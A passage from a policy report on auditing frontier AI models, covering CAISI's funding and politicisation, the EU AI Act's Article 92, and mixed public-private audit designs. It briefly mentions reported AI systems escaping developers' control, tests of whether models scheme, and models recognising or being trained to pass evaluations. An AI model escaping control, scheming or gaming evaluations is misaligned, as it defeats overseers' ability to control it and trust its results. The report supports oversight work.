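None of the three is close to becoming law. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its first day. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed Obernolte's bill as in committee in August. The Great American AI Act met opposition because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI objected to it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and its sponsors then tried to pass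 parts of it separately. The audit provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, has a bill that would also write CAISI into law, though congress.wiki describes most of its activities as voluntary. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the Pentagon write new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for its large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The proposal would cover models the armed forces already use, regardless of who else had tested them.

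The choice of department matters because each has other dealings with developers. The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, and Transformer reports that some House members have therefore discussed moving CAISI to Energy, War or State. The Energy Department runs powerful supercomputers and does national security research, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would not be neutral either. The War Department is in court with Anthropic. Obernolte's bill would allow a study of moving CAISI, but only within Commerce.

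### Why the bill stops at $20 million

Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little for the work his bill describes. When the House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

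Transformer, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reports that a procedural rule prevents a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million, and the sponsors proposed the full amount. Transformer's sources say the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. This differs slightly from Roll Call's account of Obernolte's amendment, but the result was the same.

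Even the $20 million is only an authorisation, which permits spending but does not supply the money. Congress does that in a separate law, called an appropriation, which may be smaller. For 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million. A bill authorising $100 million would therefore show that the committee responsible for science wanted a large testing centre, but it would not require the committee responsible for spending to fund one. Fees on developers would avoid the need for a yearly appropriation, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft was the only one of the three to include them.

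The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a stronger CAISI would cost up to $84 million, including computing and contractors. That is about what UK AISI spends and more than four times what Obernolte's bill would authorise. On this estimate, the bill would let CAISI do its present work better but would not give it enough money to audit every frontier developer regularly.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president, who earns $292,300 a year. Fifteen salaries at that rate would cost about $4.4 million a year. NIST already has a similar power with the same limit of 15, and the Great American AI Act would have removed that limit. Obernolte also tried to remove the limit from his own bill, but withdrew that amendment too because nobody yet knew the right number.

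### How control of CAISI changed in 2026

No law establishes CAISI, so the administration can replace its leaders or change its duties without asking Congress. In April, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then dropped him within days.

The main events of this episode are well established, but the reason for them is not. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead. The department confirmed Fall's appointment on the record. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. That motive is plausible, since the Pentagon had just declared the company a supply-chain risk, but no named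 official has confirmed it.

The White House may have begun helping to run CAISI at about the same time. According to Reuters, an unnamed senior Commerce official told The Information in October that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

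On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the hacking abilities of frontier models. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests to identify the most dangerous ones, called "covered frontier models" in the order, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm. Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Officials had until 1 August to design this arrangement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order states that it does not create a licensing system, as another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes.

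The order changed who does the testing more than it changed what developers must do. CAISI had already been testing unreleased models by agreement, and now the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies would design a separate set of tests. NIST had a part in carrying out the order, but some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal about the complaints, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Cairncross's office reportedly led much of the drafting, although it has only a few dozen staff.

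Developers may learn less from the new tests than from CAISI's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says officials will share results with them only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. It adds that a developer has little chance of challenging a designation when the evidence is secret and the order sets no standard. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training models to pass them, but developers also cannot fix problems they are not told about.

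CAISI's public reports stopped the same month. About a week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause the reports while the government carried out the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Gizmodo, and said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. The pause is no longer in much doubt, since members of Congress were asking about it by August. It may not have been complete at first, because CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 whose tests finished in early July.

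The Journal linked the pause to worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those worries are a good reason to withhold working attack methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a summary of whether a model's safeguards improved. UK AISI was publishing such summaries about some of the same companies.

CAISI also had little say when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Politico, as cited by Transformer, named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Most public information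 about these arguments comes from anonymous sources.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The department's statement in April had called him the "next Director" without mentioning this. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

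### The safety pact and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. He announced that they had signed a voluntary safety pact, which he has called "morally binding", and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises. Without such checks, the pact leaves the companies to audit themselves.

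On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testers.

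The Super Intelligence Force is a task force with no testers of its own. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including loss of control over models. According to a White House account of the first meeting, cited by Bloomberg, members discussed no new laws or rules.

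Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These reports could provide some of the evidence from real use that tests before release cannot. The force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but no law backs the warning. Anthropic also has its own reason to hesitate, because its reports would go to a senior official of the department it is suing.

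Kupor's membership could matter for auditing because his agency can approve faster hiring and higher pay for scarce specialists. He could therefore remove some of the obstacles to recruiting government auditors without waiting for Congress. The force has shown no sign yet that it plans to do this.

### More influence or less independence

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work for Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific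 questions about CAISSI, according to ABC News, which carried the story.

The two reports support each other because their sources seem to have different interests. The White House official had a reason to make the move sound sensible, while the former officials were worried about their old colleagues. However, neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding, and it is unclear whether all three officials have moved.

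Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury results to please the industry. The halt in June gives this fear some basis and shows that CAISI already had little independence. The center was still formally part of the Commerce Department when White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing, and it evidently complied. ABC News calls CAISI an independent division of the department, but its staff have never had the legal independence of a court or an inspector general.

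Others see the move as an opportunity, since an office close to the president may gain prominence and perhaps money. CAISI's experience with Mythos supports the claim about prominence, as does UK AISI's influence within its own government. But UK AISI also publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare its findings with ministers' decisions. CAISSI now has closer political ties but does not publish such reports.

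Moving three people is less likely to bring in more money. The president can ask Congress for a larger budget, and officials who rely on the testers every day may press harder for one, but the move itself does not raise the appropriation. If nobody replaces the three, CAISSI loses their time for its other work.

Decisions about a model should improve if the officials at the White House explain test results to the people making those decisions. But if the decision-makers choose which tests to run or edit the conclusions, companies and foreign governments will have good reason to doubt any result that suits the president.

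### What companies and politicians want

OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI and, since September, for private audits. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal requirement. The company's position is consistent, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because its June proposal would not let CAISI stop a release. A developer could cite a government test when the result was good and still launch a model that did badly.

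Anthropic has gone further by proposing that the government be able to block a model that fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods. He did not endorse the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, according to Biometric Update. Google, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with CAISI. The agreements show that the companies accept voluntary tests but give little indication of whether they would accept compulsory ones. In May the Commerce Department removed the web page announcing the agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

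In Congress, the disagreement does not closely follow party lines. Hawley is among the Republicans most hostile to large technology companies, and he and Blumenthal argue that Congress should not have to take developers' word about danger. Obernolte, also a Republican, wants a capable government centre with no power over companies. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supported the Great American AI Act, pressed for rules on containing models after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The Democratic commission's opposition to the draft shows that people who want federal oversight can still reject it if it would weaken state law.

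Lutnick gave the sceptics' view when he renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025. He said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The White House has also warned that heavy regulation could slow American companies in competing with China. These are arguments against compulsory tests and slow approvals rather than against better information, and the administration has kept CAISI testing models.

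Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has raised a different concern, that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. A voluntary testing centre is vulnerable to this influence because it relies on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. The House bill would increase the risk by requiring the centre to seek the companies' consent before publishing information they had shared.

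### Which legal protections would answer which complaint

A law establishing CAISI would stop an administration from quietly abolishing it or handing all its work to another agency. Transformer argues that it would also help with recruitment, since people are more likely to join an office they expect to survive. But Obernolte's bill would expire after five years and his draft with Trahan after three, so either could end during a single presidency. Congress could also keep the centre in law but not fund it.

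A statute alone would not have kept Burns in the job. Obernolte's bill requires a qualified director but sets no term of office, so the Commerce Secretary could still replace a director within a week. A fixed term would help only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Courts might also strike down limits on dismissal, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Court might treat a director who runs tests and regulates nobody differently, but Congress could not be sure of that.

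The halt to public reports is a reason to require publication, but none of the three proposals would require the government to publish the results of its own tests. Under Obernolte's bill, the director "may" publish evaluations. The Great American AI Act would require periodic summaries of private auditors' findings, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Congress could instead require CAISSI to publish a short report on each model it tests, perhaps within 60 days of the model's release, and to send any findings too dangerous to publish to the relevant committees.

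If CAISSI had to publish its reports while testing remained voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could withhold its next model. Congress could limit the problem by making participation compulsory, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, or by requiring CAISSI to name the developers that refuse. Their bill would give testers access but provides for a report only to the developer, so it would also need a requirement to publish.

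Informal pressure is harder to prohibit by law. Congress could place the centre in NIST and make its director report to the director of NIST, but a White House official could still apply pressure by telephone. Obernolte's bill requires publications to go through NIST's normal scientific review only as far as the director finds this practicable. A firmer rule would forbid officials outside the centre from changing its technical findings and require the director to report any attempt to Congress. Moving the testers out of the executive branch would protect them better but put them further from the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model.

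The House text and the Great American AI Act would partly address the complaint that officials ignored CAISI over Mythos. Both would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. With that right, the director could have shown the Mythos test results to the president's advisers before they acted. The advisers could still have ignored the results unless Congress also required a written reply.

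## Arrangements that combine government and private auditors

Even with stronger legal protection, CAISSI would not have enough people to audit every frontier developer. A government that is short of staff can bring in private auditors without letting developers choose them. One such arrangement has been in force in the European Union since August 2026, while most American versions are still proposals.

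| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does the auditor see? | Who acts on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract or research agreement | The agency | The agency | What the agency can get from the developer | The agency, within its powers |
| FFRDC | The sponsoring agency | The sponsoring agency | The same, plus classified material | Federal agencies with clearances |
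| Private evaluators embedded in developers | Government, in the main US proposal | Depends on the contract | Roughly what an employee sees | Government officials |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that join, through fees | Depends on the access rules | Government supervises the auditors; acting against a developer needs legal powers |
| Industry self-regulatory body | The industry body | Its members | What the membership rules require | The industry body, under a government supervisor |
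| Public staff re-check private audits | Government picks the sample to re-check | Government, for the re-checks | The auditor's files and the same model | The regulator, mainly against the auditor |
| EU Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | Up to everything the developer's employees can see | European Commission |

### Contracts, research agreements and FFRDCs

A government can hire private testers under ordinary contracts without a new law, and UK AISI already uses several. One, worth £2.3 million, began in October 2024 and paid for running a fund that bought tests from outsiders. According to Contracts Finder (2025), a British government database, the institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it had. The institute later took on Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, as its partner for testing models' hacking and autonomous abilities. Find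 Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records 18 bids for that work, 13 from small and medium-sized organisations. A contractor that only writes tests never has to see an unreleased model, which limits leaks, but government staff must then understand each test well enough to know what it misses.

Some specialists have no competitors. In October 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, won a British public contract with the only bid. The notice on Find a Tender gives the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons". A government with only one possible supplier cannot easily reject poor work or a higher price.

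In the United States, Other Transaction Authority lets certain agencies, including the Pentagon, sign research and prototype agreements outside most federal procurement rules. This suits AI testing because an agency cannot specify in advance a test that researchers have yet to invent. Apollo Research has urged the War Department and the intelligence agencies to use it for tests of whether models scheme and whether safeguards would contain a model that schemes. Apollo does this kind of work, so it could benefit from such agreements. However, an agency can keep returning to the same supplier with little competition. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with OpenAI was also an Other Transaction agreement, so one contracting office could buy both a model and the evaluation of it.

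Federally funded research and development centres can hold classified material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using them to improve the secret hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Pentagon to name centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

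These centres already have secure buildings, staff and defence contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend on the Pentagon for money rather than on developers. A centre that gets most of its income from defence agencies may hesitate to say that one of those agencies has misjudged a model. The centres' experience is also mainly in security and defence, so they are better suited to testing models' hacking abilities than to judging a developer's governance.

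### Article 92 of the EU's AI Act

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission has had this power, which it exercises through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Under the legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act if the documents the Commission has already requested are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the panel as 60 independent AI experts.

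The European Commission can demand far more access than CAISI or UK AISI can. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require source code, model weights and all the access that a developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, because a developer that could read the tests might train its next model to pass them.

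The regulation lets the Commission pick experts from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or run a procurement. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Recent work for a developer therefore counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. A developer can object to an expert but cannot choose a replacement.

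The Commission can order a developer to correct a problem and can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it finds on initial examination that someone has broken the Act. It cannot do so only because a model is dangerous, though a developer that had ignored a serious risk would probably have broken the Act.

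Responsibility is unusually clear in this arrangement because the Commission chooses the experts, pays them, obtains their access and acts on what they find. For the same reason, there are few internal checks on the Commission's mistakes. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, but these rules give the experts no separate right to publish a dissent.

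Article 92 is also less useful for models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI and Anthropic use models internally before release, and some of the greatest risks may arise during that period.

The AI Office began using its new powers quickly. It spent the year before August in technical talks with developers, according to the European Commission, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. These requests are the clearest public use of the powers so far, but an earlier step than an Article 92 evaluation. The office has also opened a whistleblowing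 channel, so employees can reach a regulator without going through an auditor their employer knows about.

### What the AI Office has contracted out

The AI Office sought outside help long before it had enforcement powers. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for work worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five of which cover specific risks such as hacking and loss of control. The contractors are to help the office monitor developers and assess the risks of their models.

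FAR.AI, a research non-profit, leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for three years. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, along with three subcontractors. If the six lots were equal and all lasted three years, these six organisations would share €500,000 a year, roughly what METR might pay one or two researchers. The budget can pay for useful tests, but not for a permanent team that could examine every new model in depth.

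The consortium will both test models and develop risk thresholds for the AI Office. If the office lacks the expertise to challenge a threshold, its contractors will in practice decide both what counts as dangerous and whether a model is dangerous. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot, so losing it would disrupt two parts of the programme.

SecureBio had already won a contract to develop biological evaluations for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Using the same specialist in the United States and Europe avoids paying twice for the same work. But if SecureBio's virology test were flawed, American and European testers could get the same wrong answer, and each government might take the other's result as independent confirmation.

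### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Under the arrangements above, outsiders usually examine a model for a limited time. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes a deeper approach called embedded evaluation, in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

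Leicht wants private evaluators to work in developers' offices, follow internal messages, read logs and ask executives for interviews. He argues that the most serious risks can come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test.

Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible. An embedded evaluator might see them being made. For example, a visiting tester might learn that a developer ran 200 attempts to break a safeguard, while an evaluator at the team's meeting might learn that the developer stopped at 200 because of the launch date.

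Since the evaluators could not demand changes themselves, Leicht imagines them having the phone number of an official who can intervene. If the official took the call and did nothing, the evaluators could say they had warned the government, and the official could say the warning was vague. Written warnings and a deadline for a written reply would at least leave a record of what each side knew.

Leicht suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the developers they evaluate. But every move adds to the number of people who know a developer's secrets, and someone who has learned OpenAI's may next work in Anthropic's offices. A government could reduce the risk of leaks by moving evaluators to other work for a year between developers, but it would need more evaluators.

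The politics could also change quickly. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. A programme that relied on one or two evaluators could collapse if an administration stopped trusting them.

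Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The AI Office is still working out the basics and will hold a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include how long evaluators should stay, which logs they should read, when a developer may redact or delay their findings, and how to settle disputes over the scope of their work.

### The clearinghouse

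The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit audit firms and assign one to each audit. Developers that opt in would pay fees to support the system. The proposal is meant to remove the developer's influence over its auditor without making the auditor a public employee. A firm would have much less to lose by writing a damning report, because the developer could not replace the firm.

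An earlier proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would pay for assessments from a pooled fund. An independent manager would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources. Assessors would need good security and a record of testing models for weaknesses. Pooling alone would solve less than the clearinghouse, because developers that still chose among the eligible assessors could avoid the strict ones.

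The main weakness of the clearinghouse is that joining is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and one that has already joined can threaten to leave. If five developers paid equal fees, losing one would cost the clearinghouse a fifth of its fee income. The pressure that used to fall on audit firms would then fall on the office that assigns them. Congress could prevent this pressure by making the fee compulsory, or reduce it by having federal agencies buy only from developers that take part.

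The federation argues that two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be independent and expert overseers. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss commissioners. The federation therefore wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work themselves. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure. An administration could press it to assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company, which would be harder to notice than an altered report. Choosing auditors at random from the qualified firms would help, if there were enough of them.

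There may not be enough auditors, but the federation hopes that steady funding will attract new firms. The US telecommunications agency NTIA also favoured more federal support for independent auditing in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), after commenters told it that too few people could do the work.

### An industry body under government supervision

US securities firms that deal with the public must generally join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit. It writes rules, examines its members with its own staff, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Members fund it through fees. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

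Officials and industry figures have discussed a similar body for AI, under names including "FINRA for AI". Leicht, who describes these discussions, thinks such a body could agree on standards for investigating incidents and for continuous oversight, then choose private evaluators to check that members follow them. It could start informally and gain legal force later. He reports that many observers expect it to fail or to have little enforcement power, and expect members who are sceptical about safety to water down the standards.

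The safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. A developer could therefore hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them. Desai runs an audit company that would gain from stricter rules about qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions, and an industry body could supply them in weeks by publishing a list of requirements.

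FINRA works partly because it has thousands of members and can expel one without losing much fee income. A body for frontier AI would have about five important members, and each would help write the rules it had to follow. If they agreed on a weak standard, there would be no stricter member to object.

Expulsion would also have little effect unless a law stopped non-members from releasing models. Even then, the government would have to be closely involved. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to expel members would need a supervisor that could review a technical dispute about a model within days. A supervisor with only two or three specialists would probably approve whatever the industry had decided.

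### Re-checking a sample

Private firms can do most of the auditing while public staff repeat some of it, much as back-checks in Gujarat repeated some pollution readings. Stein and colleagues likewise recommend that government institutes review other auditors' work.

Repeating a random sample of an auditor's tests is more likely to reveal misreporting when more tests are misreported. If an auditor runs 50 tests and misreports five, repeating ten at random gives the government a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the auditor misreports only the most important test, the chance of finding it is 20%. A government would therefore do better to repeat every test that the release depends on and sample the rest.

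Differences between two sets of results don't prove dishonesty, because they can arise by chance. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, ten attempts will produce at most one success about 15% of the time, and five or more about equally often. An honest auditor could therefore report one success and an honest government laboratory five. Both teams need to agree in advance on how many attempts to make and how large a difference should lead to an investigation.

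Re-checking the auditor's results also doesn't show which tests the auditor left out. Government staff therefore have to read the audit plan as well as repeat parts of it, and ask, for example, why nobody tested the model with internet access. This deliberately duplicates some work, and the developer must keep the old version of the model available until the second team has finished.

### Dividing the audit of one model

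Stein and colleagues separate three jobs in any audit: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Different bodies can do each job. In the following example, a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. A regulator approves the design of every part of the audit, and a government laboratory and private firms split the work of collecting evidence. The regulator assigns the firms and pays them from a levy. The law gives the laboratory and the firms the access they need.

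| Part of the audit | Owner | Reason | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related and white-box tests | Government laboratory | The tests need secret knowledge, and both the results and the weights are dangerous in the wrong hands | Tells the other teams which safeguards its conclusion depends on, without the secret details |
| Security review | Private security firm | Many firms already do this work for other industries | Tells the laboratory the same day if anyone could steal the weights |
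| Governance review | Private auditor | Employees may speak more freely to someone outside government | Sends a signed opinion to the regulator and the developer together, listing any evidence the developer withheld |
| Monitoring after release | Private evaluators inside the developer | The work needs a daily presence, and users may object to officials reading their conversations | Sends serious incidents and news of changed versions to the laboratory, which decides whether to test again |

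On the first day, the developer gives every team a digital fingerprint of the model's weights so that the teams can later show they examined the same version. In the second week, the laboratory finds that the model supplies a missing step for making a toxin in six of 20 attempts with its safeguards off, but refuses every time with them on. The laboratory reports that release is acceptable only while the safeguards work and the weights stay secret.

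In the third week, the security firm discovers that anyone can download the weights through a supplier's account with just a password. On its own, this looks like a serious but ordinary flaw that the developer could fix next month. Combined with the laboratory's finding, it means that a thief could get a model that helps to make a toxin and has no safeguards. The regulator tells the developer that, before the release, it must close the account and check whether anyone has used it.

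The security firm needed to know about the laboratory's result to understand how urgent its own finding was, but seeing the full result would have taught the firm's staff the missing step. The laboratory's summary should therefore include what the result depends on but not how to reproduce it. At least one person in each private team needs a clearance, so that someone outside government can check that the summary is fair.

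The example also shows how responsibility can become unclear. The laboratory tests the model and the firm tests the computers around it, but someone has to judge the system as a whole. A single official at the regulator should sign that judgement. Otherwise each team can do its own part well and assume that another has checked how the parts work together.

### When the teams disagree

More testing can settle some disagreements between public and private teams. If a private firm searches for a universal jailbreak for two weeks and finds none, but a public laboratory finds one in nine hours, the laboratory is right as long as its jailbreak works on the version the firm tested. If the teams report different success rates, they should compare the versions, settings and instructions they used, then run a larger test together.

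Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Both teams might agree that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but the private team might call this good enough while the laboratory points out that someone who tries 300 times will get about three answers. Further tests will not resolve this, so each team should write a short opinion, and a named official should decide within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, and give written reasons.

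The rules also need to specify whether a release can go ahead during those ten days. Allowing it gives the developer a reason to prolong the argument, while making it wait lets either team delay a product by objecting. For weapons-related risks, waiting is the better rule, because the developer can recover from a ten-day delay but nobody can take back copied weights or dangerous advice. For most governance findings, the release can proceed while the argument continues.

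Having government and private teams examine the same risk catches more dangers but raises more false alarms. If each team misses a real danger 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if each also raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models, at least one team will raise a false alarm about nearly 10% of them. The teams' mistakes will often be related, since both may use the same test, or the model may recognise that both are testing it. Duplication is worthwhile for the few tests where a miss could be catastrophic, preferably with methods the two teams developed separately.

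Under the voluntary American agreements, CAISI and a private evaluator could disagree about a model, and the developer could follow the more favourable report. In the EU, the Commission could settle such a dispute, because the experts who evaluate models work on its behalf and it has the power to act.

### The public staff it would take

Giving private teams half of the auditing would cut the number of government auditors needed by less than half if public staff also repeated some of the private work. The earlier illustrative estimate was 960 person-weeks of auditing a year, or about 21 full-time auditors. If private teams took half of that and public staff repeated a fifth of the private work, the government would still need 576 person-weeks, or about 13 auditors. It would also need someone to assign the auditors, read their plans and settle disputes. The private teams would have to recruit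 the equivalent of ten or eleven full-time auditors.

Filling 13 posts is still more realistic than filling 21 for an office that pays federal salaries, and the private auditors would not count against its hiring limits. If the office could fill only six or seven of those posts, it would probably do better to test fewer models itself than to stop re-checking private audits. Private firms would then be doing most of the work, and the office would have no other way to tell whether they were doing it properly.
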